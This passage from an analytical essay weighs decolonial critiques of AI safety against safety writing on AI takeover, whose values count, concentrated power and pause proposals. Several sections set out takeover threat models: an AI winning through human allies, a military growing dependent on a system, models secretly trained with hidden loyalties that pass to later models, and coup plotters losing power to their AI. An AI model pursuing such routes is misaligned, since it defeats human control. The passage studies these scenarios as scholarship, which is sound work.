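Townsend does accept that Cortés had put Moctezuma in irons by April 1520, when a rival Spanish force had arrived to arrest Cortés. The Mexica rose up soon afterwards and drove the Spaniards out, killing four to six hundred of them and at least a thousand of their Tlaxcalan allies. According to Townsend, the division among the Spaniards encouraged the revolt. Kokotajlo infers from the conquistadors' infighting that rival AI systems might also conquer the world while competing with one another. The revolt suggests that their rivalry would at least give people an opportunity to resist.

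### Allies who expected to gain

Tlaxcala, a state east of Tenochtitlan, had resisted the empire for decades. It fought the Spaniards at first, then gave them food, shelter and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. According to the archaeologist David Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, the Tlaxcalans expected a different outcome from the one they got. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect an empire that would try to govern directly.

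Historians disagree about whether the Spaniards used their Indigenous allies or were used by them. In a review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra endorses the view that Tlaxcalan leaders chose the Spaniards' route and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had deserted them for the Mexica. On this view, the final siege was a war among the region's noble factions, and the Spaniards were one participant. Grunberg replies that Cortés quickly noticed the resentment within the empire, built a policy of alliances on it, and placed himself above all his allies as the king's representative. The Tlaxcalans also acted partly out of fear. Townsend reports that Cortés burned more than ten of their villages before they made peace.

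All these accounts make takeover look less like a contest between two sides. Kokotajlo made this point in his talk, where he described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his original essay, he suggests picturing a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the second group wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers. This is a good reply to Kraus's objection that a hostile AI system might have to beat billions of people, because it would need to beat far fewer if many people were helping it.

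For example, a country losing a war might let an AI system run its supply lines, then its air defences, and finally its whole army. Each step could be sensible, because the alternative was defeat by a known enemy. After victory, the government might find that it could no longer run the army without the system. This differs from people using AI to seize power, because the government loses power to the system it relied on.

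A takeover that depends on allies is also easier to resist. The allies who left Cortés during the siege show that support can disappear when the stronger partner looks weak. Cortés found recruits because the Mexica had made enemies by demanding tribute. If the analogy holds, a world in which many countries feel exploited, or shut out of the benefits of AI, would give a hostile system more potential allies. Safety writers would then have a reason to care about global inequality even if they cared only about preventing takeover.

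The aftermath of the conquest is a less reliable guide. The Spaniards still needed Indigenous soldiers and workers, and Tlaxcala used that need to keep some self-government for the rest of the century. An AI system that controlled automated factories might need nobody, so its allies would have little to bargain with. On the other hand, Cortés could live off the land he invaded, while an AI system would start on computers that people own and can switch off.

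Kokotajlo's examples are also successes. When a listener asked him about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. One genuine example is enough to show that small groups can sometimes conquer large societies, but estimating how often they do requires counting the failures too. Even a good estimate for sixteenth-century Europeans would not apply directly to machines.

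### Reverse colonisation

The analogy puts the reader in Moctezuma's place, although many people who worry about AI live in countries that colonisers founded or enriched. In a 1990 essay on *Dracula*, the literary scholar Stephen Arata used the term "reverse colonization" for stories that put the coloniser in the position of the colonised. He connected them to late Victorian fears of decline and to guilt about empire. David Higgins argues in *Reverse Colonization* (2021) that a lot of later science fiction invites people who benefit from empire to imagine themselves as its victims.

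In 2010, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking's Most Intriguing Quotes*, Hawking compared a visit by aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which he said "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans". He warned that AI could end the human race separately, four years later. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* does apply colonisation to AI, comparing superintelligence to the British settlers who seized Aboriginal land in Australia and treated Aboriginal values as negligible.

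A decolonial critic could fairly object that such comparisons use the suffering of colonised peoples to frighten someone else. They treat the conquest as a warning about the future and leave out the descendants of those who lived through it. Ali's account of "White Crisis" would attribute the warning's appeal to anxiety about losing a dominant position.

Casting readers as the conquered can also be a way to criticise empire. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the narrator tells readers to remember what Europeans did to the Tasmanians before they judge the Martians too harshly. Kokotajlo doesn't use the conquest to criticise empire, but he says that by calling the conquistadors "successful" he means only that they achieved their goals, not that those goals were good.

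### What the objection leaves standing

The conquest can still be evidence for premise 5, since an insensitive comparison can be accurate. But one part of the decolonial critique, Mignolo's question of who is speaking and from where, does affect that evidence. Asking it is ordinary good practice when the source is a letter from Cortés to his king. Historians who asked it found that Indigenous leaders had plans of their own, and this changed the explanation of how the Spaniards won. A safety writer who relies on the conquerors' version will overestimate what a small group can do alone and may overlook the human allies who would make an AI takeover possible.

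Townsend argues that the belief that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods survived partly because people had no other way to explain the conquest without making the Mexica seem less intelligent. She attributes the gap in technology to full-time farming, which began much earlier in Eurasia because the wild plants there were better suited to it. Kokotajlo likewise credits the conquistadors with more experience rather than more natural talent. But if the two sides were equally intelligent, the conquest cannot show that greater intelligence brings power. Kokotajlo replies that if the Spaniards won without being more cunning, takeover must be even easier than he thought. That would follow only if the Spaniards' other advantages were small, which Townsend denies.

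No decolonial writer appears to have answered Kokotajlo's analogy directly. Ali begins his history with Columbus but doesn't ask whether the conquest makes AI takeover more believable, and neither do Singh and Vale, Mhlambi or Varshney. Yet their tradition gives them a better reason than most to take premise 5 seriously. Anyone who says catastrophe has already happened to colonised peoples is saying that established societies can lose control of their future to newcomers they at first greatly outnumbered.

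Critics could accept this and still reject the rest of the catastrophe argument, since the fall of Tenochtitlan is not evidence of what training does to an AI system's goals. They might also say that the way the conquest was organized resembles an AI company more than a machine. Grunberg explains that the Spanish Crown usually left conquest to private entrepreneurs, who supplied the money and men and took the risks. The Crown lost nothing if an expedition failed, and both sides could expect large profits if it succeeded.

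## How AI safety writers answer the question of whose values count

For more than twenty years, safety writers have discussed whose wishes a superintelligence should serve, and several of their proposals count everybody. If a private company built a superintelligence and could control it, the company would have to decide this question. Decolonial critics expect the answer to favour a few, since their first claim is that safety writers model the "humanity" they want to protect on people like themselves.

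Considering people's wishes is different from letting them decide. A landlord who surveys his tenants about the garden still owns it and can decide what to do with it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen if he had known better, and proposes that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole.

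The machine would first model every living person in as much detail as it needed. It would then estimate what each would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together" with everyone else. For example, it might predict someone's opinion after they had learned the relevant facts, thought for a year and lived another fifty. It would act only where these predicted wishes strongly agreed. If they were too uncertain or conflicted too much, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

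A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent, so agreement here doesn't mean a simple majority. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone's values by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would never accept his atheism, and he would never accept an instruction to implement the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to consult the whole world and allow that its own morality may be mistaken. He concludes that he should follow this advice himself, and that programmers deserve no more votes than anyone else.

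This is a serious answer to the first critical claim, because it rests on a rule that Yudkowsky would want his enemies to follow too. It also partly accommodates Mhlambi's view that people become persons through their relationships. Yudkowsky doesn't want the machine to predict what someone would become "alone in a padded cell", because people normally grow up by dealing with others.

### Who is included, and who interprets them

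Yudkowsky's procedure begins with the people alive when somebody switches the machine on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, also refers to "currently existing humans". Chimpanzees would get a say only if the human population decided to give them one. Infants are a harder case, because a six-month-old may have no wish to grow into an adult. This is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for combining everyone's wishes instead of granting each person their own wishes.

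Counting living people carries forward the effects of past killing. If conquerors killed nine-tenths of a people and its numbers never recovered, its descendants would have far less influence than if the killing had not happened. The extrapolated population might choose to correct for this, but the procedure does not require it to.

Small peoples would also have little protection against large ones. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80 percent of humanity would form one bloc and vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the machine, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thinks that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would produce its own bill of rights.

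The rules that favour strong minorities and make it easier to block changes may not solve this problem, because Yudkowsky decides later in the same paper that they may not belong in the machine's starting instructions. His reason is that a requirement to compromise would be very hard to remove. He does suggest that a "Last Judge" appointed by the programmers might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine.

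A decolonial critic would have more to say about Yudkowsky's second version of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how one should work. Yudkowsky expects that by then Fred would have rejected many of his community's beliefs, and asks whether today's Fred would even recognise the person he had become. So an outsider imagines a hunter-gatherer educated in the outsider's sciences, and treats what that imaginary person wants as what the real one wanted all along. Quijano described something similar when he wrote that colonised people came to treat a regional European culture as universal.

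The objection is weak where the missing knowledge is plainly factual, since someone about to drink from a poisoned well is better off knowing about the poison, wherever they live. It is stronger when the machine has to decide what counts as wisdom or personal growth. Yudkowsky replies that the standard should come from each person. The machine should consider only those of Fred's desires that Fred would want it to consider, so if he valued his ancestors' teachings above foreign science, that preference would count too.

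But Fred could not check the result or overrule it. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, an informed refusal "settles it", because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good. He does not apply this rule to the machine, which could override Fred's decision if it predicted that his future self would be horrified by it.

Colonial officials also claimed to know what their subjects really needed. A defender has to argue that a well-built machine would predict people's wishes more accurately than an official, and would gain nothing from a false answer. But Premise 4 of the catastrophe argument is a reason to doubt that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

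Yudkowsky acknowledges that his procedure does not remove the builders' power, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Programmers would have to turn "knew more" and "thought faster" into mathematics, and different formulations might lead to different futures. If the first attempt gave an unacceptable result, he would allow the programmers perhaps two more before suspecting them of choosing the future they liked best.

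Coherent extrapolated volition includes everyone now alive but leaves a few people to define what inclusion means. No one was ever ready to carry it out, either. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might abandon it within a year, and Arbital recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced system with complicated goals.

He also wanted people to spend less time discussing it. On a mailing list for people interested in superintelligence, he announced that speculating about what humanity's volition would turn out to be would cost 10 dollars for 48 hours or 1,000 dollars for unlimited argument until the singularity. Pointing out problems with the idea remained free. He thought such speculation was a pleasant distraction from the technical work of keeping people alive, but outsiders had the most obvious stake in this part of the subject.

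### Better reasoning or fair terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives a more general reason for leaving the choice of values partly to a machine. He argues that people's present moral understanding is probably deeply flawed and that a better thinker might see past their mistakes. He uses the term "indirect normativity" for approaches that tell a machine how to work out what is good instead of giving it a finished list.

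A decolonial critic could welcome the admission that the builders' morality may be wrong, but the approach treats moral disagreement largely as a failure of understanding. When a mining company wants land and the people living there want to keep it, both may understand the situation perfectly. Better advice won't help the residents if they lack the power to refuse. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis also implies that skill at reasoning would not give a machine the goal of finding out what is moral, so somebody would first have to give it that goal.

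The philosopher Iason Gabriel took a different approach in 2020, arguing that developers should look for fair principles that people whose moral beliefs differ could accept, rather than try to discover the one true morality. This suits the critics better because it doesn't rely on a superior mind to eliminate disagreement.

But people also disagree about what is fair. One vote for each country would give Tuvalu as much influence as India, while one vote for each person would give India more than 100,000 times as much. Whoever chooses between these rules decides much of the outcome. Gabriel's approach answers the charge of imposing a single morality, but it still needs an institution that people trust to choose the rules.

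### Carlsmith on fear of the other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines the wish for control more critically than Yudkowsky or Bostrom does. In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he asks how agents with different values should share power. He takes the danger from AI seriously, but worries that some ideas behind Yudkowsky's warnings encourage people to seek ever more control over the future.

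One of his starting points is the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that safety writers fear AI systems mainly because they are different. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, one of the essays, reports that Hanson says "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this attitude. Ali also describes a group that fears losing control to outsiders, but he is concerned with the people whom a racial order puts at the bottom, whereas Hanson wants people to be more tolerant of AI systems.

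Carlsmith replies that fearing an "uncontrolled other" is not always prejudice, since some others would kill you. This is right, though colonisers also said that the people they attacked were dangerous. A reasonable fear rests on evidence about conduct and a willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes. Carlsmith doesn't try to supply that evidence for AI in these essays. He says that concrete predictions matter more than philosophy here, and that fundamentalist Christians or deep ecologists could also want to stop AI from killing everyone.

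Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has noticed something uncomfortable. *An even deeper atheism* applies Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile to human beings. Yudkowsky thinks the future could be worthless if a very powerful machine pursued a goal slightly different from the right one. A machine that left out people's dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect experience for ever. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with some of the futures Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as one in which everyone lives in a pleasant simulation. If small differences in values can ruin the future once someone has enough power, people should fear one another for the same reason they fear AI.

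A safety writer could answer that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The hypothesis matters for coherent extrapolated volition, which can do nothing useful unless people's extrapolated wishes mostly agree.

Yudkowsky's reason for hope is that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wanted good things for everyone. Much colonial harm did not come from mutual hatred, though. Billions of people may want cheap phones, and their wishes add up too, even though the mining harms nearby communities. The hope must be that phone buyers would no longer accept this harm if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, although some of them already know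 about the mines.

Carlsmith concludes that the problem is partly one of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they can live together partly because nobody can impose their own on everyone else. His view is close to the fourth critical claim, that the remedies safety writers propose would concentrate power. But he warns that a balance of power among many AI systems would not protect people if none of the systems cared about them and they had nothing to bargain with.

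### Tolerance and the question of who owned what

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith looks for guidance in liberal political thought. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asks readers to picture kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips. Their neighbours might find the hobby pointless, but this would not justify taking their houses. He infers that a difference in values is not enough to make someone an enemy. An AI system that kills people or steals their property, however, violates boundaries that a liberal society may defend by force.

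This lets Carlsmith separate two fears that safety writers often combine, that AI systems will attack people and that their values will shape the distant future. If the paperclip-makers prospered honestly and came to own most of the galaxies, he would consider it a catastrophic waste. But he would not treat it like an invasion, and he doubts it would justify the same kind of response.

He describes these norms as Western and liberal, and admits that they are not a neutral arbiter. This goes further than most attempts to speak for humanity, and partly meets Mignolo's demand that thinkers say where they are speaking from. But it doesn't settle where the boundaries came from. A rule against taking other people's land protects whoever holds the land when enforcement begins. In Australia, that could be an Aboriginal people or the settlers' heirs, depending on whether enforcement began before or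 after British settlement.

Carlsmith recognises that it is hard to say when something becomes someone's property. He compares competition for distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle land where nobody lives. The galaxies may be empty, but colonisers have described inhabited land as empty too. A liberal answer to the decolonial critics would therefore need both rules for respecting what people own now and an account of how to put right what was taken before those rules applied.

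Carlsmith also asks why coherent extrapolated volition includes only humans. If fairness is a reason for programmers to include people whose values differ from their own, it may also be a reason to include AI systems that have moral status. If different values alone justified excluding those systems, they could equally justify excluding many people.

This consistency creates a problem for the critics' side of the argument. A company that could copy such a system a million times might create a million new claims to influence while people in poor countries still had none. Carlsmith accepts that the details are difficult and proposes no voting rule. As with posthuman successors, a wider definition of who counts could leave existing people with a smaller share.

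### Asking people what they want

Developers can ask people about their values without a superintelligence. Varshney complained that users had no say in the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried another method in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the American public what principles a model should follow.

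Public consultation answers part of Varshney's complaint because it can bring in principles that a company's staff would have missed. But Americans cannot speak for humanity, and even if a consultation included people in every country, its organiser would still choose the questions, turn the answers into training instructions and decide whether to use the resulting model. Work on "pluralistic alignment", which aims to make AI serve people with differing values, has the same problem if one developer decides which differences to accommodate.

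A smaller group with real authority could have more control over a model than a large sample of survey respondents. A district's mothers and nurses would have that control if they could make a health service withdraw a model that gave bad advice. Mohamed, Png and Isaac want communities to have this kind of power.

Surveys can also record the effects of injustice as though they were free choices. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that disadvantaged people may learn to lower their expectations even when this is against their interests. A worker who labels data for an AI company might ask only to be paid on time, because nobody has ever offered her a secure contract.

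Here Yudkowsky's method has an advantage over a survey because it is based on what she would want if she knew what was possible. But it also lets someone else decide that she doesn't know her own interests. Telling her about the alternatives and letting her choose would avoid both problems, but it would take much longer and work only if the company had to respect her answer.

### Survival first, but on whose terms

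Many safety writers are impatient with the question of whose values count. Carlsmith reports that when someone asks whose values AI should follow, Yudkowsky's allies reply that everyone is about to die and the questioner is fighting over a "poisoned banana". If nobody can control a superintelligence, it will serve neither the rich nor the poor, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to pursue any values. Carlsmith adds that arguing over whose values will win could encourage rivals to race to build superintelligence first.

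The critics respond by asking on whose terms people would survive. Bristow and colleagues describe their suspicion that a group made up mostly of highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds mistakes its own priorities for impartial concern. This is a reason to examine what the group wants others to accept in return for safety, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

Suppose one plan would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent and leave a few companies in charge of AI, while another would cut it equally and share control among many countries. The value of survival gives no reason to prefer the first plan. If the second plan cut the risk only to 6 percent, people would have to weigh one percentage point of extinction risk against a large difference in who governed them. Reasonable people might still choose the first plan, but they would be making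 a political choice as well as a technical one.

Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that human survival was not enough. He worried about machines that would protect human life and prevent pain but take away people's liberty, and he wrote that solving the technical problem would be pointless without "a nice task" for the machine. He and the critics agree that the question of values matters but disagree about when to deal with it.

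Postponing the question of whose values count is reasonable only if it will still be open later. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to keep it open by letting humanity replace the original procedure. A company or government that already controlled a superintelligence would have much less reason to let anyone reopen the question, so people may need to bargain over the terms before the danger has passed.

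Some people might also refuse the whole arrangement. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* complains that even the AI giants' chief adversaries, including Yudkowsky, share their "universal approach". Coherent extrapolated volition fits this description, because one machine would act for everyone, including communities that wanted nothing to do with it. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that humanity could later choose to let individuals go their own way, whereas an arrangement that began with separate individual wishes could never be undone. That is a good reason to design such a machine cautiously, but it does not give those communities a say in whether anyone builds it.

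### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

Safety and ethics researchers might settle some of this more easily if they worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. To study collaboration, they included the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

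They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two authors in the same field. If safety and ethics specialists had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. This is good evidence of a divide between specialists.

The 83.1 percent figure may be less informative about everyone else, because it appears to exclude the 51 percent of authors in the network whom Roytburg and Miller class as mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both fields. Their separate figures for each field imply that for every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, within a single field, with no room for collaborations involving a mixed author. Unless Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one field, the figure leaves out the people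 most likely to connect the two.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected authors. To check this, they compared the real network with versions in which they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. The first two rows of the table cover the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled |
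|---|---|---|
| Chains passing through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains passing through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly change when the labels are random. A few prolific authors would hold this network together even if the two fields did not exist, so their importance is poor evidence that the connection between safety and ethics is especially weak. The last row is better evidence, because it shows that researchers in different fields are harder to connect than would be expected by chance.

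None of this measures whether researchers read one another. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship instead of citations, and two people can answer each other's arguments carefully without writing a paper together. "Ethics" in their data also mostly means work on fairness, accountability and transparency. Ali wrote in a journal of religion and Carlsmith on his own website, so a study of computing conferences would miss both.

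The safety field is also more varied than a division into two camps suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with systems that fail when their data are noisy or unusual, a problem that concerns engineers whether or not they expect a catastrophe. This is partly because the search terms included "robust" and the review left out the online forums where much of the debate about extinction takes place.

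Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating safety as mainly about existential risk drives away researchers who care about safe systems but reject predictions of extinction. They want the field to accept a wider range of motives and concerns. That would let more people call themselves safety researchers, but it would not by itself give the people who live with AI systems any control over those systems.

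Roytburg and Miller suggest using methods from AI ethics that involve affected people in design to work out which "human values" safety researchers should protect. They also propose joint projects, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Such a test could hold safety and ethics researchers to each other's standards. Its designers would still have to choose which groups to include, and a model could pass while treating a group they had overlooked badly.

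## Concentrated power and calls to halt superintelligence

Decolonial critics and AI safety writers seem closest on the question of who should control AI systems. Decolonial critics object that a few companies already dominate AI, and some safety writers fear that a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else. Researchers can design a joint safety test without agreeing on who should control the systems they test.

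### How AI companies gather power now

Muldoon and Wu follow AI production from the mine to the finished product and call it a "colonial supply chain". It starts with metals such as tantalum. About 60 percent of the world's tantalum comes from Africa, but the people closest to a mine often gain the least from it. AI companies also need people to sort and label data, and hire many of them through online platforms that hide workers' identities and give them few ways to contact clients. Being anonymous and paid by the task makes it hard for them to ask for more. The countries that supplied the materials and labour then become dependent on the products. Nigeria, for example, imports 90 percent of the software it uses.

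OpenAI used Kenyan workers employed by Sama, a San Francisco firm, to make ChatGPT less likely to produce abusive text. They worked nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse, and some said the work had scarred them mentally. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though the comparison is rough because it sets take-home pay against a legal minimum. Sama said its business had lifted 50,000 people out of poverty.

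The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar case about OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that AI companies resemble empires because they take what belongs to others, such as writers' and artists' work, and rely on cheap labour. Her examples include Venezuela, where economic collapse left many educated people desperate for income, and labelling firms recruited them for very little money. Hao also argues that AI companies employ so many AI researchers that they can shape what the public learns about the technology, and that they justify their power by saying a good empire must outrun a bad one. She grants that they do not use the open violence of colonial rule.

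The word "colonial" fits some parts of this better than others, since many data workers live in the United States. Muldoon and Wu also point out that European powers once exploited China, which now pursues its own expansion, and they warn against treating everything Western as bad. Their account explains better than an ordinary complaint about monopoly where the harms fall and why the people who bear them have so little say. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it could be right even if premise 1 of the catastrophe argument is false.

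### How AI could free rulers from needing people

Someone who wants to seize a state normally depends on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's jobs.

A head of state might demand military systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped train later ones, it could pass its hidden loyalty to systems that governments and armies bought. Or the leaders of a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check them for hidden loyalties,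 and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful models.

A coup of this kind could also lead to an AI takeover. One commenter on the forum post about the paper argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control the AI. If the system had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. Anyone who accepts premise 4, that training does not reliably give AI the intended goals, therefore has another reason to fear a coup.

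Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without people's work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

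Suppose AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Firms would have to replace their workers or lose business to competitors that did. Households would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to care what those households wanted. The state would get its revenue from taxes on AI profits, so it would gain less from educating its citizens or listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and can ignore much of their population. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, a government would no longer have to worry that human forces might refuse to fire on a crowd.

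Even if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the worst case, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so solving the problem in premise 4 would not necessarily prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that progress in AI continues without interruption. A law or a shortage of chips or electricity could interrupt it. However, AI might become good enough to replace most workers before any of these took effect.

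### Whether dependence on labour protects people

Safety writers and decolonial writers both fear rulers who don't need the consent of the people they rule, but they differ about labour. According to research cited by Muldoon and Wu, demand for data workers is built into the industry because companies keep giving AI harder tasks. On this view, companies need data workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when companies no longer need these workers even as a group.

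To illustrate how the economy serves people, Kulveit and colleagues describe someone buying coffee, which countless people acting mostly in their own interest helped bring to the shop. They admit that the coffee trade has problems, but its history is a harder test of their argument than they acknowledge. In the late 1780s, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, grew about half of the world's coffee. The colony depended completely on their labour, but this did not protect them. Planters worked them to death and bought replacements from Africa.

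Kulveit and colleagues could reply with their claim that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Saint-Domingue did collapse, but only after about a century of French rule, when enslaved people began a successful revolt in 1791. Their victory is also a reason to take the safety texts seriously, because the revolt would have been much less likely to succeed if the planters had owned automated soldiers. People whom no law protects may have the most to lose if revolt becomes impossible, because it is their last resort.

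The two literatures also start from different judgements of the present. Kulveit and colleagues call today's societies "fairly aligned" with what humans want, and say in a footnote that they aren't arguing about whether these societies are just. A decolonial critic would ask which humans they mean. A policy that preserved everyone's present influence would leave a Congolese miner with almost none. *AI-enabled coups* raises a similar difficulty by treating a coup as a break with legitimate government, whereas Muldoon and Wu describe companies that already have power over people who never agreed to it.

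Kulveit and colleagues mention colonised peoples once, to illustrate how human culture might flourish and still lose influence. They compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but are marginal in the states around them. They do not discuss how these cultures became marginal. Settlers and governments took land by force and sent Indigenous children to schools designed to erase their languages. This history resembles a deliberate seizure of power at least as much as a gradual loss that nobody intended.

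### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter says that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (text in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). A decolonial critic could make the same objection to this concentration of power.

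Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell nevertheless rejected the letter, which had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI come from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four also named the concentration of power among those harms, a complaint they shared with the letter.

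Some of their objections concerned the letter's backers. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. This is a good reason to distrust his motives, since a pause would have helped a latecomer catch up, but it does not show that the pause was a bad idea. Mitchell's complaint that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" was stronger, because no one can enforce a limit without a way to measure whether a system exceeds it.

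The four critics called the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imaginary, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. That position has become much harder to defend since AI systems began proving major mathematical results. Even in 2023, the critics could have supported a pause for their own reasons, because six months without larger models would have given legislators time to work on labour and transparency rules. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

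People outside the United States also objected to the way AI leaders discuss risk. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* presents a letter from experts who complained that technology executives and their publicists had long defined the dangers of technology, while the experts' own communities suffered disproportionate harm. The signatories include Gebru, Rosemary Ajayi of the Digital Africa Research Lab, and Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar Internet Project.

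### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The second condition partly addresses the critics' concerns, because a technical solution alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition.

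The best-known signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mary Robinson, a former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights. Gebru and the main decolonial critics of AI safety did not sign. This is weak evidence about the critics' views, because people leave statements unsigned for many reasons. Torres wants a stricter ban, one that no consensus could lift.

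The statement doesn't specify which public has to support superintelligence. If it means the public in the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, it would count about 1.75 billion people and leave out nearly four-fifths of humanity.

A month earlier, the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch had explained its priorities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects making AGI and superintelligence the main focus. It objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then discuss how to align it with human values instead of whether they want it.

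This is a fair criticism of executives who say that nobody can stop AI, but it poorly describes people who want to stop it. Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Yudkowsky as an example of the pessimistic kind of determinism, but its title includes the words "we need to shut it all down". Someone who believed superintelligence was inevitable would have no reason to write that. Loi and colleagues also complain that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten companies' business models. But banning superintelligence would threaten the business model of any company whose investors are funding an attempt to build it.

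Loi and colleagues make a more promising argument about how catastrophes come about. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a danger to everyone. They acknowledge that their claim that longtermists neglect such causal chains needs more research. If the chain is realistic, a safety writer would have a reason to defend a Kenyan data worker's rights even if preventing extinction were the only goal.

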